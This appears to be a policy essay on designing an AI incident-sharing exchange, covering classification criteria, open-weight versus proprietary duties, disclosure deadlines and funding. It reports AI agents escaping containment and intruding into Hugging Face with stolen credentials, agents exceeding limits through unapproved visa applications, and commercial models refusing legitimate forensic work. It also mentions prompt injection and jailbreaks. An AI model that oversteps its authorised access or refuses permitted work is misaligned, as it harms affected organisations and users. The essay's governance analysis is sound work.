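| Collection | Who sorts the entries | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Its editors, working from public submissions | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part |
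| OECD monitor | Software that scans news reports | "Incidents", which led to harm, and "hazards", which plausibly could |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | MITRE, working from organisations' confidential submissions | Mainly security incidents involving AI systems in use |

The AI Incident Database accepts *alleged* harm, so a company cannot keep a case out by denying it. The editors must judge which allegations are credible. Outside groups can add their own classifications to the same incidents, so several interpretations of a case can appear side by side, an approach some CVE Board members prefer for disputes.

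The OECD's software has no stake in an individual case, but its classifications depend on what journalists write. If every early article calls an event a "glitch", the software has little other information to use. A company's press office can influence the classification through early coverage, without contacting the OECD.

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Contributors submit reports in confidence, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with other participants. The programme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. That background suits attacks on AI systems better than intrusions by them, such as the one in July. Outsiders can't check MITRE's classifications because the reports are confidential.

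The same event can therefore count in one collection and not in another. A case in which a criminal uses a deepfake to imitate a finance director belongs in the AI Incident Database and probably counts as an incident for the OECD. It fits MITRE's collection less well, because the criminal fooled a person and not an AI system. Anthropic's 20 visa applications caused no evident harm, so under the OECD's definitions they would be a hazard at most. An exchange that counts breaches of an agent's limits would classify them as an incident.

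These differences are useful if people can see them, because the collections serve different purposes. But a company that wanted to look safe could cite whichever collection had the fewest entries about it. Every published count should come with the definition it uses, and an exchange should record which of the other collections' definitions each case meets.

### A workable rule

An AI exchange could still use the developer's expertise without letting it make the first decision. The developer would have five business days to comment on a report and supply evidence. The host's analysts would then classify the report, whether or not the developer had replied.

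The exchange should publish its criteria, with worked examples, before it receives any cases. Like the CVE programme, it should not apply changes retroactively, so that nobody can remove an embarrassing entry by rewriting a definition. The criteria need particular care where a company says its product did not really fail.

| The developer's claim | When to accept it | What happens to the report |
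|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person deliberately used the system to cause harm, and the system stayed within its authorised limits | The exchange counts it separately as misuse |
| Expected behaviour | The person affected had clearly agreed to that specific behaviour | The exchange keeps it and checks whether others were surprised by the same behaviour |
| Out of scope | The event falls outside a list published before it happened | The exchange refers it to a collection that covers it |

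The condition for treating behaviour as expected is strict because developers write their own documentation. Under the CVE rules, authorities may excuse default settings that are widely known and consistently well documented, but should treat surprising ones as vulnerabilities. An AI exchange should be stricter, since a general warning that "agents may make mistakes" could otherwise excuse almost anything. If an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, that should not count as misuse by the customer.

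A second reviewer with no stake in the case should check every decision to reject a report or downgrade its severity. Where possible, the reviewer should not see the developer's name. These checks need not take much staff time. If an exchange received 1,000 reports a year, rejected or downgraded 300, and spent two hours on each review, the reviews would take 600 hours, or about a third of one analyst's working year. Accepted reports would need only spot checks, because the developer has a strong reason to contest those.

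The exchange should give written reasons to anyone whose report it rejects, citing the criterion, describing the evidence and explaining what new information would change the decision. At the January meeting, the CVE Board broadly agreed that clearer explanations would probably prevent some disputes. The exchange should also publish how many reports it rejected on each ground in each industry segment. If it classed 40 percent of reports about one segment's products as misuse but only 10 percent for another segment, the gap would not prove bias, but someone should have to explain it.

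The reporter, the affected organisation and the developer should all be able to appeal to the panel of outsiders that hears complaints about findings. In these appeals the panel could decide the category itself, because it would need only the report, the criteria and the two reviewers' reasons. A 30-day limit would stop cases from staying open indefinitely. If the evidence supported both views, the panel could mark the entry "disputed" and publish both explanations, and the exchange would give its totals with and without such entries.

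Appeals would not help with a near miss that stayed inside one company, because nobody outside would know enough to object if the exchange accepted the developer's label. The second reviewer should therefore also examine a random sample of internal cases where the developer and the analysts agreed on the category, and ask for the logs.

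## Applying the same rules to open and proprietary systems

Even if an exchange classified every report fairly, its rules could burden some developers much more than others. SAFE's draft would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure. A company that runs its model on its own servers and has its customers' email addresses can do this without much trouble. A company that has published its model for anyone to download can't, because it doesn't know who has a copy.

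SAFE promises that its processes will apply equally to open and proprietary systems, but somebody will have to decide what happens when one kind cannot comply with a rule. If open-weight developers could not comply and the exchange enforced the rule anyway, it would drive them out. If it excused them, proprietary developers would have duties that their competitors did not.

The distinction between open and proprietary systems is also blurry. Some developers, such as OpenAI, offer both open-weight and proprietary models, and a cloud provider that rents out an open-weight model may hold logs much like a proprietary developer's. It is therefore more useful to ask who ran the copy involved in an incident than whether its developer is open or proprietary.

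### Who can perform each duty

| Duty | Proprietary model | Open-weight model, unmodified | Open-weight model that a deployer modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer, from its logs; customers, from the effects | Whoever runs the copy | The deployer |
| Report | Developer or customer | Whoever runs the copy; the developer, once it hears | The deployer, naming the original model and the changes |
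| Preserve evidence | Developer keeps the logs and the model version | Whoever runs the copy keeps the logs; the model stays public | The deployer keeps the logs and the modified model |
| Notify | Developer contacts its customers | Developer publishes a warning; deployers contact their own customers | The deployer contacts its customers and the original developer |
| Fix | Developer repairs or withdraws the model | Developer publishes a new version; deployers must install it | The deployer, with the original developer's help if the flaw was there from the start |

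A proprietary developer can search its logs for signs of trouble across all its customers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight developer cannot watch how people use its model, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because staff of Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. They suggest indirect methods, such as monitoring modified versions on public sites and learning from the abuse of similar proprietary models. These might reveal a new type of misuse, but they would rarely reveal an agent's mistake inside one company.

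A developer may not understand its own logs, however. OpenAI says that its security team discovered its agents' anomalous activity in July. But *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they were already revoked. A proprietary developer also sees little of what happens at the customer's end. It might record an agent's payment without knowing that nobody had approved it.

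Whoever detects an incident is usually in the best position to report it. Axios reported that SAFE's draft calls for model deployers and cloud providers to take part as well as developers, so companies that run an open-weight model could report its incidents to the exchange. Getting them to join is difficult. A handful of developers could report on most use of proprietary models, but thousands of hospitals, shops and software firms might run an open-weight one, and most of them will never have heard of SAFE. Open-weight developers could help by publishing an address for incident reports and forwarding what they receive. The four-business-day deadline would start when they received a report.

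A deployer that modifies a model takes on more of the work. Suppose a hospital trains an open-weight model further on its own records, and the resulting agent sends patients' files to the wrong clinic. The hospital may not have been reckless. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards. Analysts could download the original model and check whether it made the same mistake. If the hospital had customised a proprietary model through the developer's service, analysts would need the developer's cooperation to make that comparison.

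An incident often involves more than two parties. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. An exchange could ask each deployer which version it started from, then trace the model's history back from there.

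The evidence available to investigators differs between open-weight and proprietary models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports identify the exact model and system version, and that investigators of severe incidents get access to the same version in the same runtime environment. An open-weight version stays available to everyone. The developer of a proprietary model may have replaced or withdrawn the version involved, as OpenAI did with the main model in the July intrusion. But that developer will usually have the logs, while a small company running an open-weight model may have kept none.

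The victim of an incident sometimes has the best evidence. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. It had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. An exchange that accepted submissions only from the developer would have missed this evidence.

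OpenAI's products show how remedies differ between proprietary and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a proprietary model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If somebody found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one, but it could not make anyone switch.

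Rules written with hosted models in mind can be meaningless for open-weight ones. One option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) is to require the original developer to monitor whether customers' modifications have compromised a model's safeguards, and to cut off those customers if they have. The developer can do this only while it controls access to the model. However, a deployer of an open-weight model can repair its own copy without waiting for the developer, which a customer of a proprietary service usually cannot do.

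It is probably fairest to assign each duty to whoever can perform it, and to give open-weight developers extra duties before release in place of those they cannot perform afterwards. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers tamper with their own models before release, for example by training them for harmful tasks, to see what an attacker could make them do. They also describe Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, a wider group then got access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An exchange could ask for the records of such tests whenever an open-weight model is involved in an incident.

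### Why raw counts mislead

If a proprietary model had 30 reported incidents in a year and an open-weight model had six, a newspaper might well conclude that the proprietary model was five times as dangerous.

But suppose people detect and report 60 percent of the proprietary model's incidents and only 10 percent of the open-weight model's. Dividing the reports by these rates gives likely totals of 50 incidents (30 ÷ 0.6) for the proprietary model and 60 (6 ÷ 0.1) for the open-weight one, even though the open-weight model had only a fifth as many reports.

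The exchange would have to estimate the detection rates, which it could do by comparing two lists of incidents. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. If the exchange already knew about 30 incidents involving the proprietary model, and victims separately reported 20, of which 12 were among the 30, the estimated detection rate would be 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. If it knew about six incidents involving the open-weight model, and victims separately reported ten, of which only one was among the six, the estimated rate would be 10 percent.

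The second estimate is fragile. If two of the ten incidents had matched instead of one, the detection rate would be 20 percent and the estimated total would fall from 60 to 30, so the ranking depends on a single report. The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, but a spectacular failure is likely to appear on both, which would make detection look better than it is. The exchange should publish a range for each model and not rank models whose ranges overlap.

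Even correct totals would not show which model is safer to use, because people may use one much more than the other.

| | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 30 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents | 50 | 60 |
| Hours of use | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 5 | 3 |

With these usage figures, the open-weight model would be safer, but it would be more dangerous if people had used it for less than 12 million hours.

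A proprietary developer can calculate its usage from its own records, although it may not want to publish the number. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one download might be used for a one-minute automated test and another might run a bank's customer service for a year. The exchange could compare open-weight and proprietary models more fairly by asking cloud providers for the hours of use and incidents of the open-weight models they host. That would leave out copies that people run on their own machines, where incidents are hardest to see.

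### What each segment can complain about

Proprietary developers can argue that incident counts put transparent developers at a disadvantage. If a developer had 50 incidents a year and raised its detection rate from 30 to 60 percent, its reports would rise from 15 to 30 although its models were no more dangerous. It would have paid for the extra monitoring, and competitors could cite the higher count in their sales pitches. Its managers would then have a good reason to cut the monitoring budget, which would leave everyone knowing less. This is a strong argument against raw counts, but an exchange could address much of it by publishing each developer's estimated detection rate next to its total.

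Open-weight developers can make the same complaint, because they are transparent in a different way. Anyone can take their models apart, retrain them and publish what goes wrong. The Linux Foundation argues that closed systems can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If that is true, some of the difference in known flaws reflects how closely people could look. An exchange should keep flaws that researchers find in tests separate from incidents that happen in use, so that a model does not look worse just because researchers study it more.

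Proprietary developers also complain that open-weight developers escape duties that everyone else bears. A proprietary developer has to pay people to read logs, warn customers and repair models. An open-weight developer can publish a model, benefit from its popularity and answer every question about an incident by saying that it has no way of knowing. Excusing it for this rewards its choice to release the model in a form it couldn't monitor. Casper and colleagues add that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An exchange is unlikely to receive reports from whoever runs those models.

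The best reply is that a rule developers cannot follow amounts to a ban. If an exchange required open-weight developers to recall every copy of a faulty model, they would have to leave the exchange or stop publishing models, and their proprietary competitors would benefit. Some open-source developers already fear that SAFA would create such barriers.

The extra duties before release would narrow this gap but not close it, because no amount of early testing will find every fault. One approach in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Regulators and developers have to make that judgement, but an exchange can help by stating the limits of each remedy. For example, it can state that nobody can withdraw a faulty open-weight model and that only the developer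 can check whether a fault in a proprietary model has been fixed.

### Hugging Face's forensic work

Advocates of open models often cite Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion. To analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face had to send a model large volumes of real attack commands. It wrote that the guardrails of the commercial models it tried first blocked these requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said they were also slower and more expensive to use.

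Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, one of Z.ai's open-weight models, on its own machines. It said that using AI agents on the log let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model locally kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, within its systems.

The Linux Foundation went further, claiming that the defenders could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because they had access to open models. Jernite credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack quickly. But many of the repairs that Hugging Face listed, such as closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, don't obviously depend on any particular model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It distributes open-weight models, so it had little commercial reason to add that.

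The episode shows that running a model on one's own machines has a real advantage, because no provider can refuse the work or see the data. It doesn't show that only an open-weight model could have done the job. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that controlled access to their most capable hacking models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a proprietary model might have completed the analysis. Giving the same log to both kinds of model could test this, but there is no sign that anyone has done so.

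It also doesn't show that open-weight models are safer. A model that will analyse attack commands for a defender may do the same for an attacker. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers can use capable models anyway. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, thought the answer was controlled access, not removing guardrails. These views are compatible if vetting is quick enough to help a company under attack, but that is doubtful for a small firm with no contacts at OpenAI.

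A neutral finding would recommend that companies arrange, before an incident occurs, access to a model that will do forensic work. It could explain that downloading an open model keeps credentials in-house, while applying for vetted access to a proprietary one requires less hardware. Recommending only one of these options would favour one segment of the market.

Nationality could bias an exchange as much as commercial interest could. Schneier predicted that if the intruder had been a Chinese company's model, the result would have been an international crisis. An exchange run mostly by American firms would face that pressure the first time it received a serious report about GLM, a Chinese model.

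### Sending one report to every developer

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both open and proprietary models may need to warn a dozen companies. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a system for doing this, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

A researcher would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policies it violated. If the flaw was a kind of bad output, the report would include how often it occurred. The researcher would send the report to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who could help fix the problem, including data providers, system developers and the sites that distribute models. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules, and would offer rewards for safety flaws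 as well as security flaws.

The centre would help open-weight developers most with reaching the people who use their models. Even if a developer had no idea who those people were, a distribution site could put a warning on the model's page, and a cloud provider could replace its copy. For proprietary models, the centre would stop one developer from keeping a shared problem to itself. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

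Longpre and colleagues also surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. On 1 July 2026 it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

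Unlike the proposed centre, FLARE-AI stores nothing by default, and the person reporting decides who gets the report. This largely avoids the custody problem, because there is no collection of reports for a vendor to control. But nobody checks whether a developer acted on a report, and nobody can count the reports or look for patterns in them. An exchange would still have to receive copies and do that work.

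Routing also depends on the report naming the right model. People often publish modified open-weight models under new names, so a report might never reach the original developer unless someone has recorded which model came from which. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for embedding a fingerprint in a model so that others can recognise its descendants, but say these techniques are harder to sustain once the weights are public.

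Chinese developers may be harder still to reach. Longpre and colleagues consulted Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, and acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organisations. Z.ai was not on the list, although Hugging Face relied on a Z.ai model a year later.

The centre would also find it harder to keep a flaw in an open-weight model secret. A dozen proprietary developers could repair a shared flaw before anyone announced it, but the centre might have to warn hundreds of deployers about a flaw in a popular open-weight model. One of them would probably leak it to people who would use it to attack the others.

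## Who can delay or block publication

An exchange can publish a flaw too late or not at all, while a leak makes it public too early. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish its guidance "where appropriate", so whoever decides what is appropriate could keep an accurate, fairly classified finding from everyone outside the exchange.

### What there is to publish

Suppose an agent escapes from a hacking test because an engineer left the test machine connected to the internet, and it then uses stolen passwords to enter a supplier's systems. The exchange could produce two documents from the developer's report, each with different grounds for secrecy.

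| Document | Contents | Who can fairly withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw report | Logs, prompts, passwords, names of companies and staff | The developer, and the supplier for its own data, permanently |
| De-identified case | What happened, without names | Nobody permanently; either company can ask for a delay if readers could copy the attack |
| General lesson | Advice to check from outside that test machines cannot reach the internet | Nobody, except briefly if it would help an attack in progress |

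Most arguments will be about de-identified reports. Removing names, as NASA does for pilots, hides a company less well when only a few companies could have been involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes ways to report incidents involving agents, recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. But a category such as "containment failure" doesn't tell an engineer what to check. An exchange could publish the broad category first and a fuller account once it had several similar cases.

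### The Traffic Light Protocol

The colour codes on FS-ISAC's alerts come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use to limit who sees a document. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, the protocol began in 1999 at a British government centre for protecting infrastructure, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, took over standardising it in 2015. The current version has four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

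| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source of the information chooses the label that limits sharing, and recipients need the source's explicit permission to share more widely. A source may choose red or amber because of a risk to somebody's reputation, privacy or operations. The labels have no expiry date and cannot be appealed, so a developer that marked a report Amber+Strict in 2026 could still be keeping it from outsiders in 2036.

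Letting sources control who sees their reports works fairly well for threat intelligence, because it makes a bank more likely to share a warning, but it works badly for lessons. FIRST says that an "organization" can be as broad as the whole membership of an information-sharing body, so every SAFE member might read an Amber+Strict lesson while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have not joined, could not.

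A plain amber label would favour companies that provide cybersecurity services. It lets recipients pass information to their clients, and FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from them. CrowdStrike could therefore warn its paying customers, but an open-weight developer could not post the same warning on its model's download page, which may be its only way to reach the people who run the model. A green label would also forbid a public warning.

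An exchange could use the labels for raw reports and treat itself as the source of everything its analysts write. Its lessons would then be labeled clear by default, and any stricter label on a lesson would expire on a stated date.

### Deadlines in software security

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets a fixed period to repair it, and then the finder or a coordinator publishes it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since 1988. It sums up the process in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

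CERT/CC and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, have different deadlines.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the report | 90 days after the report |
| If the vendor fixes the flaw in time | Usual deadline, open to negotiation | 30 days after the fix |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days to fix it |
| Extension | Case by case, for example if a technical standard has to change | 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix in that time |

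CERT/CC adopted its 45-day disclosure rule in October 2000, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still applies the rule whether or not a patch exists. According to its guidance to vendors, the 45 days start when CERT/CC first tries to contact them, so a vendor can't gain time by ignoring the email.

Before Google's Project Zero adopted its 90-day deadline, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025). Of 1,927 flaws reported since a 14-day extension became available in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

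These figures come from the team that wrote the policy, which concedes that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. The figures are still good evidence that a fixed date speeds up repairs and that a short extension removes most of the remaining conflict.

Google has a conflict of interest because its Project Zero team sets disclosure deadlines for flaws in competitors' products. The best safeguard is that Project Zero lists its exceptions, so a competitor that suspected favouritism could check them. By its count, it had granted longer extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that it kept private for 216 days.

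Governments can block publication too. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). China also bars anyone from sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to tell an American exchange about a software flaw that its agent had exploited. The exchange should record such gaps so that readers don't take missing reports as a sign of safety.

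### Why an AI failure may have no patch to wait for

The waiting period mainly gives vendors time to write a patch and customers time to install it. Many AI failures don't require this delay. Anthropic's July cases came from a configuration error, so other developers only had to check their own settings, and each week of secrecy would have left them exposed to the same mistake.

Other failures can't be fully fixed. Retraining may make an agent misbehave less often without stopping it, and nobody can replace every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. If publication had to wait for a full fix, the developer could postpone it forever by truthfully saying it was still working on one.

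Some flaws also affect many developers at once. Longpre and Appel warn that this makes it riskier to reveal a flaw before everyone has dealt with it. But if publication had to wait for every developer, the slowest one would in effect decide when the public found out. If 12 developers each had a 90 percent chance of fixing a shared jailbreak within 90 days, and worked independently, the chance that all 12 would finish in time would be 28 percent.

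An exchange should therefore publish a fixed number of days after it receives a report, whether or not a repair exists. When a vendor says that a flaw is invalid or that it won't fix it, Project Zero publishes the details, marks the case "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's reply. An exchange could do the same when a developer dismisses an agent's action as expected behaviour, since the developer would no longer have a reason to ask for secrecy.

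### Confidential reports, public lessons

In his CircleID essay, Gabriel Accascina argues for publication. SAFE's draft would make publication subject to safety, and he asks, "safe for whom?" The answer could be the company whose system failed, the users who are still exposed or the researchers trying to understand the weakness. He accepts that some reasons to withhold information are legitimate, but thinks that damage to a company's reputation or business should not quietly be treated as a danger to the public. The Traffic Light Protocol, by contrast, lists reputation as a reason for secrecy.

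His default is "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions should be narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited. The company concerned could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but could not decide on publication alone. His model is NASA, which opens its database and its safety bulletin, *CALLBACK*, to all pilots, regardless of employer.

Accascina also argues that secrecy eventually harms the members of a closed network, because outsiders keep making mistakes that the members already understand. The July intrusion supports his argument, because OpenAI's failed containment harmed Hugging Face, which later helped draft SAFE. If SAFE had already held a lesson about containing agents and kept it from non-members, one of its own members could have been harmed as a result.

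The comparison with aviation is weaker on one point, because some AI lessons would help attackers as well as defenders, whereas a bulletin about a confusing runway marking helps pilots but not criminals.

### The case for delay

If an attack is still going on, publishing what investigators know could show the intruder which traces to erase. But CERT/CC and Project Zero both tend to disclose faster when attackers are already using a flaw, because the people under attack need to know. An exchange could fairly withhold how it was tracking an intruder, but it would rarely have a good reason to delay the warning itself.

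A report may also contain other people's secrets, such as customer records or passwords in an agent's logs. The developer has no right to make these public. Editing solves most of this problem, but not as easily when the agent used an unpatched flaw in another company's software, as happened in July.

As a partial solution, Project Zero began a trial, announced in Willis (2025), in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. An exchange could likewise announce that an agent escaped through a flaw in outside software, then add the details when the disclosure deadline for that flaw expired.

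Criminals could misuse some details, so an exchange should publish the type of jailbreak and which models it works on, but not the prompt. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, it said it would still not publish code for exploiting a flaw, according to the magazine Government Technology. Project Zero does publish such code, arguing that turning it into a practical attack still takes a lot of work. That argument doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because anyone can paste one into a chatbot.

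Secrecy also protects less than it once did. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said the private mailing list for security flaws in the system's core had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Attackers with similar tools can presumably find those flaws too. But the volume of reports leaves maintainers less time for each repair. The security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. That is a reason to allow short extensions, but not open-ended ones.

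The most serious objection is that companies would stop reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. It gives European aviation as a counterexample, where a 2014 regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names, and avoids punishing reporters. Removing names would protect the leading AI developers less, though, because there are so few of them.

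Letting companies veto publication could bring in more reports but teach outsiders less. Suppose an exchange with a veto received 100 reports and companies let it publish lessons from 20, while an exchange without one received 50 and published lessons from 45. The first would have more information, and its members might benefit from private warnings, but outsiders would learn more from the second. Nobody knows the real numbers, so an exchange should track how many reports it receives after each rule change.

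In either case, the exchange should have clear rules, so that a company knows before it files a report what will be published and when. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, nine allow public disclosure, but researchers complained that the systems give too little information about anonymity and publication.

### A publication procedure

The timetable below is for a report that arrives on 1 March 2027. It uses CERT/CC's 45-day deadline for publishing the lesson and Project Zero's 90-day deadline for publishing the case.

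1. **1 March:** The exchange gives the report a number and tells the reporter the publication dates.
2. **8 March:** A public list shows the number, a broad category and both dates, without names.
3. **31 March:** The analysts send drafts of the lesson and the case to the companies concerned, which have ten days to correct errors of fact.
4. **15 April:** The exchange publishes the lesson.
5. **30 May:** The exchange publishes the de-identified case.

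Urgent warnings to affected organisations would go out immediately. If the exchange received very few reports, it would have to update the public list only monthly, because an entry that appeared a week after a well-known incident would identify the company.

**The default should be to publish.** If publication needed five votes from a nine-member board, four directors from one segment could block it whenever one of the others was absent. If delay needed five votes, the same four would need a fifth director's vote. Keeping the board out of the decision would be better still.

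Corrections should concern facts. If a developer showed that its agent entered a system on 9 July instead of 10 July, the analysts would change the date. The developer could not insist on replacing "the containment failed" with "the agent exceeded expectations", but it could make that objection in a published reply.

An extension would need a reason from a list the exchange published in advance. Reasonable grounds would be an attack in progress, a third party's secret that editing cannot remove, a usable method of causing harm, or a legal order. A pending lawsuit, a falling share price, or a product launch would not qualify. Each extension would last up to 30 days, and the public list would show the reason and the new date.

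Someone with no stake in the outcome should decide whether to extend a delay. One member of the three-person appeal panel could rule within a few days, and the other two could hear any challenge to that ruling. If those two disagreed with each other, the exchange would publish. The panel would need substitutes for members with ties to the companies involved.

An exchange should have its correction process running before it publishes anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of public reports about agent failures, with 336 records in its main set. Its creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they closed the collection for analysis. A company that thought its entry was wrong would have had to seek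 a correction from people whose employer might gain from the error.

Disagreement should appear beside the finding. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when they contradict its own assessment. An exchange could give each company concerned 500 words, due before the publication date so that a late reply couldn't delay publication. A company could sign its reply or remain anonymous. Members of the findings committee who voted against a finding could explain why. The exchange should name them, but not members who withdrew from the case, because a notice that Nvidia and Hugging Face had both withdrawn would reveal whose case it was. The exchange could publish withdrawals once a year, without linking them to cases.

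**A log should record every change to a finding.** *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that a receiving body give each initial report an identifier, link later reports to it and automatically time-stamp them all. Reporters would also mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This would let readers distinguish a company that had learned more from one that had changed its story. For published findings, the log should show the old and new wording, the date, the reason and the role of whoever requested the change, such as "developer" or "affected organisation". If the exchange had to delete a password it had published by mistake, the log would show the deletion but not the password.

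The log should also record the exchange's own delays. Project Zero labels a flaw "Deadline-Exceeded" when it publishes because a vendor has run out of time. An exchange could apply the same label to any case it failed to publish by the due date without granting an extension. If the host held back a finding about a large sponsor, the delay would then be public.

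## Who pays, and what happens if the host fails

A sponsor with no power over publication still decides whether to pay for another year. If its grant is up for renewal in June and the host is due to publish an unwelcome finding about the sponsor's products in May, the host's director will see the risk even if the sponsor says nothing. The director might think it worth softening a sentence in the summary to keep analysts employed. Koivula and Tlaie point to research on financial auditing, where this kind of dependence has tilted findings towards what the client's managers want.

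Longer grants with staggered end dates reduce the pressure sponsors can put on the database's director. If five sponsors each sign for five years and one grant expires each year, the director has to worry about only one renewal at a time.

Funders can also influence findings by deciding what analysts study. Suppose a host has six analysts who cover everything, and a security vendor pays for three more to work only on prompt injection. The host would probably publish many more findings about prompt injection, and readers would think the problem was growing. Even if every finding were accurate, the vendor would benefit from that impression because it sells protection against prompt injection. An unrestricted grant of the same size would let the host choose what to study.

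Members may offer staff instead of money. A company that lent three of a host's nine analysts could recall them halfway through a case, cutting the host's analytical capacity by a third even though its budget was unchanged. Those analysts would also know that the company decides their promotions. A host could sensibly accept borrowed staff to build its software or reporting forms, but not to analyse incidents.

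### How the CVE programme nearly lost its contract

Reliance on one payer is the most serious of these problems. The US government has always been the only funder of the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. CISA pays MITRE to run the catalogue under a contract that has to be renewed.

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract was about to expire and that service might be interrupted. The message leaked almost immediately, according to a board member's account in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). MITRE confirmed the same day that the funding would lapse on Wednesday, which gave security teams around the world about a day's notice. MITRE said that an interruption would harm national vulnerability databases, incident response and critical infrastructure,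 according to Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*.

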